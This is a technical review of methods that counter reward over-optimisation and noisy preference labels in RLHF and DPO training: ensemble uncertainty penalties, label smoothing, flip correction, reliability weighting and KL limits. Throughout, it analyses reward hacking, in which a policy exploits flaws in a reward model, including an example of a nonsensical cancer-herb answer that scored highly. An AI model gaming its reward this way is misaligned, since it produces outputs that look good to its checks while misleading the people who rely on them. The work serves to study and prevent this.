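Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of an ensemble. They took the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation, or WCO), or the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation, or UWO):

$$r_{\text{UWO}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\, u(x,y)^2$$

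Coste and colleagues compute the variance $u^2$ for this rule by dividing by the number of models $K$, not $K-1$. The choice of rule matters when the models disagree. In this invented example, response B has the higher mean, but both pessimistic rules score response A higher.

| Response | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest score | UWO, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
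| B | 0, 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

In their main experiments, Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter reward models on the same pairs with different random seeds, and measured quality with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They first tested selecting the best of up to 12,500 responses. With 25% of the training labels flipped, selecting by the ensemble's mean reward still led to over-optimisation, while worst-case optimisation (WCO) and uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) did not. The ensemble methods ended with up to about 75% more gold reward than a single reward model, although this percentage is hard to interpret because the reward scale has an arbitrary zero.

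The reinforcement learning results make a better argument for the uncertainty penalty. WCO and UWO reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of $\beta = 0.01$ eliminated the rest without visibly lowering the gold reward. A single reward model needed a KL penalty twenty times as strong to prevent over-optimisation, which substantially lowered the final gold reward. The uncertainty penalty thus let the policy move further from the reference model without harm. It also largely kept the policy from moving towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. Under label noise, the variance among the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% under UWO.

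*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead. The standard deviation has the practical advantage of being in the same units as the reward. If a developer doubles all the rewards, a standard-deviation penalty also doubles, but a variance penalty quadruples and so becomes harsher relative to the rewards.

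To save memory, Zhai and colleagues froze the main network and trained each ensemble member as a small set of add-on weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). These members were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in the policy's training and then hardly distinguished good responses from over-optimised ones. The researchers therefore added a training term that pushes the members' weights apart, after which the disagreement rose more gradually.

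They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. Training on the ensemble's mean still produced clear over-optimisation. In runs with four random seeds, adding the penalty improved the gold reward and lowered the final proxy reward. Pessimism should produce this pattern if most of the proxy gains it removes are false. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can also discourage good responses that differ only slightly from the training data.

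### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, WCO and UWO from a single formula. They treat a response's reward as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who may swap it for a worse one, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The lowest value the adversary can reach, with the cost included, is

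$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-r/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing, so $\tilde r$ is close to the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $\tilde r$ approaches the lowest possible score, as in WCO. If the rewards are Gaussian, the formula becomes $\bar r - u^2/(2\beta)$, which is UWO with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues recommend that value of $\lambda$ as a default, which would spare developers from tuning it. But the value depends on giving the adversary the same $\beta$ as the policy's KL penalty, which they do only for simplicity. At the KL strength of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, $\lambda$ would be 50, whereas they set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in one of their reinforcement learning runs. The Gaussian shortcut can also penalise too heavily. For response B above, at $\beta = 0.5$, the exact formula gives 0.74 and the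 shortcut gives −0.84, which is lower than any of the five scores. The variance estimate also has a typical relative error of about 71% for five models.

The same derivation gives an optimistic result, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{r/\beta}$, if the developer averages over the possible rewards instead of guarding against the worst. This is higher than the mean reward, so responses with uncertain rewards get a bonus. Uncertainty therefore justifies a penalty only because optimisation favours whatever the reward model overrates. The growing disagreement that Coste and colleagues measured is evidence that it does.

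### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several large reward models during training is expensive. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one. A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of features $h$, its last layer, and multiplies them by weights $v$ to get the score. The features draw on pretraining with a vast amount of text, but the weights come only from the preference pairs, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to the weights:

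$$u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{h^\top M^{-1} h}, \qquad M = \kappa I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

The sum runs over the responses in the reward model's training data, $\kappa$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible, and $b$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Jin and colleagues' penalty for linear problems has the same form. Suppose there are two features, and the training responses vary widely in the first but hardly at all in the second, so that $M$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The uncertainty is then $0.1b$ for a response with features (1, 0) and $b$ for one with features (0, 1).

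The proof that this quantity bounds the reward's error assumes an infinitely wide network, so the bound needs testing on real models. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter proxy on labels from a 13-billion-parameter gold model, and found that the uncertainty rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. On Reddit summaries, the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models did not rise steadily with the gap.

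Subtracting $u$ from every response's reward assumes the worst error for each response separately, even if no single set of weights could produce all those errors at once. AdvPO, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, instead finds the one set of plausible weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. Its penalty depends on the difference between the average features of the policy's responses and those of a set of reference responses. If half the policy's responses have features (0, 1), half have (0, −1), and the reference features average to zero, the separate penalties average $b$ but AdvPO's penalty is 0, because any change in the weights that lowers one half's scores raises the other's by the same amount.

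Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 together with human labellers to compare the trained policies. On summaries, AdvPO won 75% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF and lost 18%. Much of this advantage came from the reference responses, which were good on this dataset. Against a version of RLHF that also used them, AdvPO won 55% and lost 39% on summaries, and won 35.5% and lost 25% on the Anthropic conversations. These narrower margins are the better estimate of how much penalising uncertainty helped.

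Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise uncertainty in best-of-$n$ selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. They train a small network to reproduce the internal features that a reward model computes for typical responses. The network's error is larger for unusual responses, so they use its squared error $\alpha$ as the measure of uncertainty and select the response with the highest $r - \lambda\alpha$. Some exploration methods use the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty, called curiosity, and Yu and colleagues call their penalty caution. Training the small network requires sample responses but no preference labels.

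They sampled up to 512 responses per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and checked the answers against known solutions, so their measure of quality does not depend on another reward model. They trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any number of responses, then the accuracy at 512.

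| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty greatly reduced the damage from hacking on all three sets. On the two harder sets, however, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked better than combining reward and typicality. The reward model's scores had become misleading on those sets, and the penalty helped mainly by overriding them.

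Typicality is also a limited guide to correctness. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first among 1,000 candidates, and the penalty moved it to 996th. They attribute the drop to the answer not following the required format. A wrong answer in the usual format could escape the penalty.

### Carrying the penalty into DPO

All these methods score fresh responses, so the penalty can reach text that the preference data do not contain. DPO trains only on the recorded pairs, and there the penalty shifts the margin, as described earlier. Houliston and colleagues derive this shift by replacing $r$ with $r - u$ in the RLHF objective. The best policy becomes

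$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_u(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)-u(x,y))/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives the usual DPO expression plus $u$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + u(x,y) + \beta \log Z_u(x)$$

In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, $Z_u$ cancels and the uncertainties remain. The loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\big(m + u_w - u_l\big)$$

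Uncertainty about the chosen response therefore weakens the pair's pull, and uncertainty about the rejected response strengthens it. The table shows the pull at $m = 0$, along with a variant in which Houliston and colleagues add the two uncertainties instead of subtracting one from the other.

| $u_w$ | $u_l$ | Pull with $u_w - u_l$ | Pull with $u_w + u_l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
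| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Houliston and colleagues consider the larger update in the third row desirable because it lowers the probability of a response of unknown quality. That follows from pessimism, but it conflicts with their other aim of shrinking the updates from pairs whose labels may be wrong. If the rejected response is uncertain because it may be the better one, the label may be wrong and the update should be smaller. The last row is just as much of a problem, because a pair in which both responses are uncertain produces as large an update as one in which neither is.

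To stop the uncertainties from cancelling, Houliston and colleagues propose a multiplicative penalty, which they call the energy factor. They replace the reward in the RLHF objective with $r\,e^{-u/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks the reward. Solving for $r$ now means dividing by that factor, so its sign flips in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mult}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log\sigma\Big(e^{u_w/\tau}\,\beta\, g(y_w) - e^{u_l/\tau}\,\beta\, g(y_l)\Big)$$

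Each response's implicit reward, $\beta g$, now has its own multiplier of at least 1. Two equal uncertainties no longer cancel, because they multiply the whole margin. GDPO also aims to reduce the influence of doubtful pairs, but it multiplies the margin by a number below 1. The two methods therefore change the loss in opposite directions, and the energy factor makes the first update from a doubtful pair larger.

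The derivation has two further weaknesses. First, multiplying by a number below 1 lowers a positive reward but raises a negative one, from −2 to −1 if the factor is a half. Bradley–Terry depends only on differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is which responses the factor penalises. Second, $Z$ no longer cancels when the two multipliers differ. Houliston and colleagues drop the leftover term, arguing that $Z$ is usually close to 1, but adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies an ordinary $Z$ by $e^{c/\beta}$, so whether $Z$ is close to 1 also depends on the zero point.

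*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* reports that discounting rewards by a factor reduced hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The tests used small grid worlds and simulated robots, with artificial annotators, and applied the discount directly to the rewards of actions. They therefore offer little evidence about a loss computed on fixed pairs of texts.

### Testing the penalties on GPT-2

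Houliston and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, on the Anthropic conversations. They took the uncertainties from the ensemble of five reward models described earlier. They tried each penalty at 10%, 30% and 50% of the average implicit reward, and scored the trained models' answers to 500 test prompts. They also scored answers to the 50 prompts whose recorded responses had the highest combined uncertainty.

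| Answers from | Mean reward, 500 prompts | Mean reward, 50 most ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen responses | 0.306 | −0.350 |
| Fine-tuned starting model | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Difference of uncertainties, 30% | 0.021 | −0.292 |
| Difference of uncertainties, 50% | −0.015 | −0.086 |
| Sum of uncertainties, 30% | 0.042 | −0.349 |
| Energy factor, 10% | 0.056 | −0.069 |
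| Energy factor, 30% | 0.099 | −0.083 |

On the full set, the energy factor scored higher than DPO at every strength. Its best score was 0.100 above DPO's, compared with a gap of 0.457 between the human-chosen and human-rejected responses. The best additive version led DPO by only 0.022, which is within the stated margin of error. The penalised models' scores also fell less than DPO's when the researchers varied how randomly the models sampled words.

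The results on the ambiguous prompts do not show that attenuation helps. The sum of uncertainties reduces the influence of every uncertain pair, but its best score on these prompts, −0.289 at a strength of 50%, was slightly below DPO's. At 10% it scored −0.559, lower than the −0.524 of GPT-2 before fine-tuning. The scores on this subset are also hard to trust, since the evaluator rated the human-chosen responses below the starting model's answers. The stated standard errors are about the same for 50 prompts as for 500, although those for 50 should be roughly three times as large if the scores vary as much.

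A larger problem is that the same ensemble supplied the uncertainties and evaluated the policies. The experiment had no gold reward, so a policy that had learned to produce answers this ensemble overrates would appear to have improved. In one of Houliston and colleagues' examples, a model trained with the additive penalty was asked which herbs could cure cancer and produced an incoherent list that included barbiturates, raisins and "Lampshade". The ensemble gave this list a score of 3.125, but gave only 0.648 to the human-chosen response, which advised against using herbs to cure cancer. The five reward models disagreed only slightly more about the list than about the human-chosen response, with standard deviations of 0.272 and 0.249, so a penalty on disagreement would barely have narrowed the gap between the two scores.

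It is also unclear which penalties the researchers applied. Their derivation and list of methods multiply the implicit reward by $e^{u/\tau}$, but a table comparing their method with earlier work gives the factor as $e^{-u/\tau}$. These are different algorithms, since the first raises the multiplier on an uncertain response and the second lowers it.

Another doubt is whether the uncertainties used in training were informative. An appendix reports the ensemble's average standard deviation as 0.039 for both chosen and rejected responses, and the two values agree to nine decimal places. The deviations must be equal within each pair because the researchers had converted the pair's two scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so whenever one probability rises, the other falls by the same amount. If training used these values, $u_w - u_l$ was zero for every pair apart from rounding, and the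 additive penalty contained no information. The paper does not make clear which values training used. Training may have used the deviations of the raw scores, which differ in the herb example (0.249 for the chosen response and 0.246 for the rejected one).

If both responses in a pair had the same uncertainty $u$, the energy factor would multiply both by the same amount, and the loss would be ordinary DPO with $\beta$ multiplied by $e^{u/\tau}$. Houliston and colleagues set $\tau$ so that a response of average uncertainty has a multiplier of 1.3 at the 30% strength. Their DPO baseline used $\beta = 0.6$, so the average pair in the best-scoring run would have had a $\beta$ of about 0.78. They tuned the baseline over $\beta$ values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. A run of plain DPO at 0.78 would show how much of the improvement came from the uncertainties.

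## The case for softening or correcting the labels

Confidence weights and reward penalties leave the recorded label unchanged, even when it overstates a preference. For example, if seven out of ten readers would prefer one answer, the data may record only that it won. A smaller weight does not fix the overstatement, because a weighted DPO loss still falls as the margin grows without limit. Advocates of softening or correcting labels therefore argue for changing the label instead of the weight.

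*ROPO* (2024) reports that many studies have found noise levels of 20% to 40% in preference data, whether people or language models did the labelling. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attributes unreliable labels to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise, and low-effort or hostile feedback. Labels can be overconfident or reversed, and these faults sometimes call for opposite changes to the loss.

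### Finite targets

Label smoothing comes from classification. Ordinary training gives the correct class a target probability of 1, which a network can approach only by raising that class's score without limit. If the target is smoothed to 0.9 and the remaining 0.1 is spread over the other classes, the best scores are finite. *Enhancing Language Model Alignment* (Huang, Sharma and Mao, 2024) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that smoothing can improve accuracy on new data and tolerance of wrong labels.

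Mitchell applied the idea to DPO in a 2023 technical note and called the result conservative DPO (cDPO). If $q$ is the softened label, the probability that the chosen response is really the better one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big(q \log \sigma(m) + (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)\big)$$

The first term pulls the margin up with strength $q\,\sigma(-m)$, and the second pulls it down with strength $(1-q)\,\sigma(m)$. The difference simplifies:

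$$\text{pull} = q - \sigma(m)$$

The pull is zero at a target margin of $m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $\sigma(m) = q$. The target is 2.20 for a label of 0.9, 1.10 for 0.75 and 0 for 0.5. Above the target, the pull is negative and lowers the margin. In the usual version, every pair has the same label $q = 1-\varepsilon$, so the pull is DPO's pull minus $\varepsilon$ at every margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a finite target by a different argument. If one response always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is. Unanimous preferences are likely in small samples even when opinion is divided. If 80% of readers prefer a response, three readers will all choose it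 about half the time. They suggest that RLHF is partly protected because its separately trained reward model never reaches infinite rewards.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Since $m$ is $\beta$ times the difference in gains, IPO's target is $m = 1/2$ for every pair. This target corresponds to a shift in the log-probability ratio of 5 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 1 at $\beta = 0.5$, so $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves even when the labels are unanimous. For example, suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model writes each half the time, and one always wins. IPO gives the winner a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$, whereas DPO pushes that probability towards 1 in both cases.

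A wrong label that the policy strongly contradicts can do more damage under IPO's squared loss than under DPO. A pair's pull under IPO is proportional to $\frac{1}{2} - m$, where $m$ is its margin, and has no upper limit, while its pull under DPO never exceeds 1. If the margin falls from 0 to −2, the pull grows fivefold under IPO but less than twofold under DPO.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports mixed results for IPO on language models. Models trained with IPO beat GPT-4's answers more often than those trained with DPO on the Anthropic helpfulness prompts (21.7% versus 16.2%), but much less often on Plasma Plan (31.5% versus 66.2%).

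### Undoing random flips

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) addresses a different fault, reversed labels, and assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being reversed. Suppose 90% of readers would prefer the better answer in a certain kind of pair, and 20% of labels are flipped. The better answer then wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. If a policy has to fit many such pairs with one margin, DPO settles at $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, well short of the correct $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. The flips have already softened the data, and conservative DPO with $q = 0.8$ softens them again, which lowers the margin to 0.59.

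Robust DPO (rDPO), the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the expected effect of the flips. With $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on one pair, the corrected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\;\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A flipped label swaps $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the $\ell(-m)$ terms cancel, and $\ell(m)$ has coefficient $\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon} = 1$. The expected loss therefore equals the loss with correct labels.

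Under rDPO, the pull becomes $\sigma(-m) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$. For a flip rate of 20%, rDPO adds 0.33 to DPO's pull, whereas cDPO subtracts 0.2, even though both methods are designed for noisy labels. rDPO also increases the pull from flipped pairs, and it works only because correct pairs outnumber them.

The unbiased loss has $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times the variance of the DPO loss on the same labels, and Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO needs more data than DPO on clean labels by the same factor. The factor is 2.8 when 20% of labels are flipped and 25 when 40% are. The developer also has to know the flip rate, as the proofs assume, or tune it on validation data.

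The correction also works only on average. rDPO keeps pushing the margin up however large it gets, so the loss on a single pair can fall without limit. This is harmless if the policy has to fit many similar pairs together, because their conflicting labels stop the margin from growing indefinitely. But a large language model can memorise individual pairs, and most pairs have only one label. The guarantee on the final policy's reward covers a much simpler case, where the log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features.

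Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs with a clear difference in reward, after flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99, so rDPO's correction removed all the measured damage. The test was favourable because the task was easy and the noise was exactly the kind the theory assumes. The order was the same on the Anthropic conversations, with both corrections set for a 10% flip rate. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model improved its win rate over the starting point by 51.2% with rDPO, 45.8% with DPO and 39.2% with cDPO.

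### Uniform and individual smoothing

Uniform smoothing softens the label on an obvious preference as much as on a near tie. A developer who has some evidence about each pair, such as several votes or a larger model's rating, can set $q$ separately for each pair.

Huang and colleagues derive how much smoothing to use. A single label gives a noisy estimate of the gradient that the true preference probability $p$ would produce. Smoothing reduces the variance of this estimate but adds bias. At a smoothed label of 0.5 the variance is zero, since the gradient is the same whichever response won. The amount of smoothing that minimises the expected squared error is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.18 when 90% of readers would prefer the same response and 0.42 when 70% would.

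Since $p$ is unknown, their method groups pairs by the policy's confidence and measures how often the recorded label differs from the policy's prediction in each group. It then smooths each group's labels by that frequency. For example, if the policy gives its favoured response a probability of about 0.8 in some group, and the labels differ from its prediction 30% of the time, the labels in that group become 0.7.

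This method can also soften the labels twice. When 90% of readers agree, the votes already include the 10% who dissent, so plain DPO would settle at a probability of 0.9 given enough votes. Huang and colleagues show that their method settles at 0.82, and at 0.58 when 70% agree. They regard this caution as a benefit, though the benefit is clearer when data are scarce. In simulations with up to 500 parameters and 1,000 training examples, smoothing by the true uncertainty gave better predictions on new examples, on average, than no smoothing. They describe the results for language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters as competitive with DPO.

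Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, obtain a related effect by guarding against the worst plausible error in each preference probability. They prove that this is equivalent to penalising overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, and report better robustness to noise on standard benchmarks and a public health task.

The GDPO paper objects to smoothing even when the soft labels are accurate. If two answers are equally good, $q$ is 0.5 and cDPO's pull is $0.5 - \sigma(m)$. A pair that has reached a margin of 2 because of what the policy learned elsewhere gets a pull of −0.38, whereas GDPO would apply no pull. The paper argues that cDPO's update is unnecessary and forces the probabilities of the two answers into balance.

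A margin of 0 restores the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities rather than making them equal, so that description is not quite right. If the reference model made one answer 100 times likelier, cDPO would keep it 100 times likelier. This is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the two rewards are equal.

The objection is stronger when applied to the text the policy writes. In the GDPO paper's toy problem with 100 possible responses, cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its most probable response stayed in a low-reward region where the training data had a peak. DPO and GDPO shifted more probability to high-reward responses. A language model that always picks the most likely next word would reproduce the low-reward peak, which may explain why cDPO's plans lost so often in the experiments described earlier. A smaller $\beta$ would move the policy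 further for the same margin, so part of the failure may be due to tuning.

Smoothing has a better record at predicting preferences. The same researchers tested whether each trained policy's implicit rewards picked the better of two plans. All the methods did well on pairs like those in training, with DPO at 94.0%. When the pairs contained plans by GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, DPO's accuracy dropped to 61.6% and 66.3% respectively, and cDPO had the highest average accuracy. This fits another result from the film reviews, where Chowdhury and colleagues also trained a separate reward model with the smoothed loss and then applied reinforcement learning. Smoothing raised the final reward from 0.78 to 0.87 there, although it had lowered the reward in DPO. With the correction for flips instead, the reward was 0.94.

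Smoothing therefore looks more useful for fitting a reward model than for training a policy directly. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, give further evidence that it is less useful for training policies. They trained three models on a standard public dataset without flipping any labels, and compared each method's answers with DPO's on seven sets of prompts. Conservative DPO won more than half the comparisons in only 3 of the 21 combinations of model and prompt set.

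### Correcting pairs that the policy contradicts

Unlike smoothing and rDPO, several methods from 2026 try to identify which labels are wrong, mostly by treating a strongly negative margin as a sign of a bad label.

Winsorised DPO (wDPO), from March, corrects strongly inconsistent pairs and caps extreme losses. Winsorising means replacing every value beyond a cut-off with the cut-off itself. With a hard cap of 2 on the DPO loss, for example, a pair whose margin is below about −1.85 would have no gradient. The revised version, *CompassDPO* (2026), still relies on the implicit reward margin but presents the method as a way to control how unreliable pairs distort each batch's update.

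In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (July 2026), Qu, Li and Yuan proposed learning the correction. They prove that weights can undo the effect of flips if they depend on which response the label favours. In the earlier example, where flips reduce a 90% preference to 74%, labels favouring the better answer would need about 3.2 times the weight of those against it to restore the 90%. Equal weights would leave the optimum at 74%. Weighting of this kind therefore has the same effect as correcting the labels.

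Their weights come from a small network that takes as input the difference and the sum of the two responses' implicit rewards. Researchers usually train such networks by checking whether the weights they produce lead to a policy that fits a set of clean labels. Qu and colleagues replace the clean labels with a consistency test. They translate each prompt into Chinese and back into English, and adjust the network so that the policy's preference between the two responses stays the same. They report improvements over several DPO variants on Reddit summaries and the Anthropic conversations, mainly at medium and high noise rates. But the proof assumes a check against clean labels, and consistency is a weak replacement because a policy that has learned to prefer longer answers will prefer them under both wordings of the prompt.

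Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, treats every pair as a mixture of three cases: correct, flipped and tied. It compares the pair's margin with the running average and spread of all margins. A high margin shifts the mixture towards "correct" and a low one towards "flipped". The loss combines ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that keeps the margin near zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO because the margins carry no information at the start. Over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with DPO on average, and the next-best method won 55.5%.

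Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, published in October, want to leave most pairs untouched. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability $w$, the probability that the label transmits the true preference and not its opposite:

$$P(\text{recorded label}) = w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. At $w = 0.5$ the pair has no effect, and at $w = 0$ the label is reversed. Training maximises the logarithm of this probability, which gives

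$$\text{pull} = \frac{(2w-1)\,\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)}{w\,\sigma(m) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-m)}$$

Although $w$ resembles cDPO's softened label, it reduces the pull of a contradicted pair much more. At a margin of −2, the pull is 0.88 in DPO, 0.54 in cDPO with $q = 0.66$, and 0.09 in RW-DPO with $w = 0.66$.

The algorithm first trains with ordinary DPO. It then divides each margin by a robust estimate of the margins' standard deviation, sets new reliabilities, trains further and repeats. A penalty on low reliability keeps the reliability $w$ at exactly 1 for every pair whose margin is positive (the policy ranks the pair as labelled) or negative but above a cut-off, which was 0.85 standard deviations below zero in the language-model runs. A pair two standard deviations below zero gets a reliability of about 0.66 on the first pass. With these settings, no pair's reliability can fall below one half,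 so the method down-weights suspicious pairs but never reverses their labels.

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and repeated each run with three seeds. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels, so a score of 50% means the two did equally well. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate.

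| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Plain DPO lost 4 to 7 points for each additional 10% of labels flipped. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO at every level, even though it had the correct flip rate, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. Both results agree with the calculation that flips already soften the labels. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO lost nothing. PLC-DPO scored one point higher than RW-DPO without added flips, but at 10–30% flips the difference between them was smaller than the variation between seeds.

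It is less clear that RW-DPO and PLC-DPO succeeded by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. When Luo and colleagues recomputed PLC-DPO's corrections on the final model, the share that fell on flipped pairs equalled the flip rate, as it would if the corrections were random. Both methods also beat DPO on the original dataset, with no flips added. They may fix errors already in that dataset, or they may improve training in some way that has little to do with wrong labels. A run that assigned RW-DPO's weights to randomly chosen pairs would help to separate these explanations.

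Any such method is also limited in what it can detect. Luo and colleagues prove that, when flips are as common as correct labels, even a model that exactly matched the true preferences would misjudge whether a single label had been flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$, where $m$ is the true margin. This probability is 12% at a margin of 2 and 50% for an evenly matched pair.

In their simulations, preferences are linear in a few features. When labels were flipped at random, RW-DPO cut the relative error of the estimated preferences from 0.632 to 0.381. But the angle between the estimated and true preferences, which determines how well the model ranks responses, was 0.378, almost the same as DPO's 0.383. With correct labels, it was 0.150. The improvement came mostly from restoring the strength of the preferences, which flipped labels make look weaker, rather than from correcting their direction.

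When flips occurred only on clear-cut pairs, RW-DPO found 95% of the flipped pairs, and 91% of the pairs it flagged were flipped. The direction improved, with the angle falling from 0.150 to 0.092, close to the 0.078 that correct labels gave. Discarding the most suspicious pairs did almost as well, at 0.095, so in this test finding the wrong labels mattered more than correcting them.

Systematic errors are harder to deal with. Luo and colleagues also tied the label flips to a feature unrelated to true quality, as might happen if annotators favoured confident wording. The first round of DPO then learns the bias, and pairs that contradict it look suspicious, even when they are correctly labelled. RW-DPO's angle was 0.566, compared with 0.591 for DPO and 0.153 with correct labels.

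## The case for limiting how far the policy moves

The methods so far all need some sign of which labels or rewards are doubtful, and that sign can be wrong. Other researchers leave the training examples unchanged and limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. They argue that a reward model is most accurate on text like its training data, so reward hacking should increase as the policy moves further away.

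### What the KL penalty does

The usual limit is the KL penalty. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under this penalty, $\pi^*$, is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$. To see why, solve for the reward and substitute the result into the penalised objective. For any policy $\pi$, the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(x,y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

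Only the last divergence depends on the policy, and it reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference model writes a particular response 1% of the time, and the reward model scores it 3 points above every alternative. The best policy writes it 17% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 80% at $\beta = 0.5$ and almost always at $\beta = 0.1$. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the reference model can produce at all as $\beta$ approaches zero.

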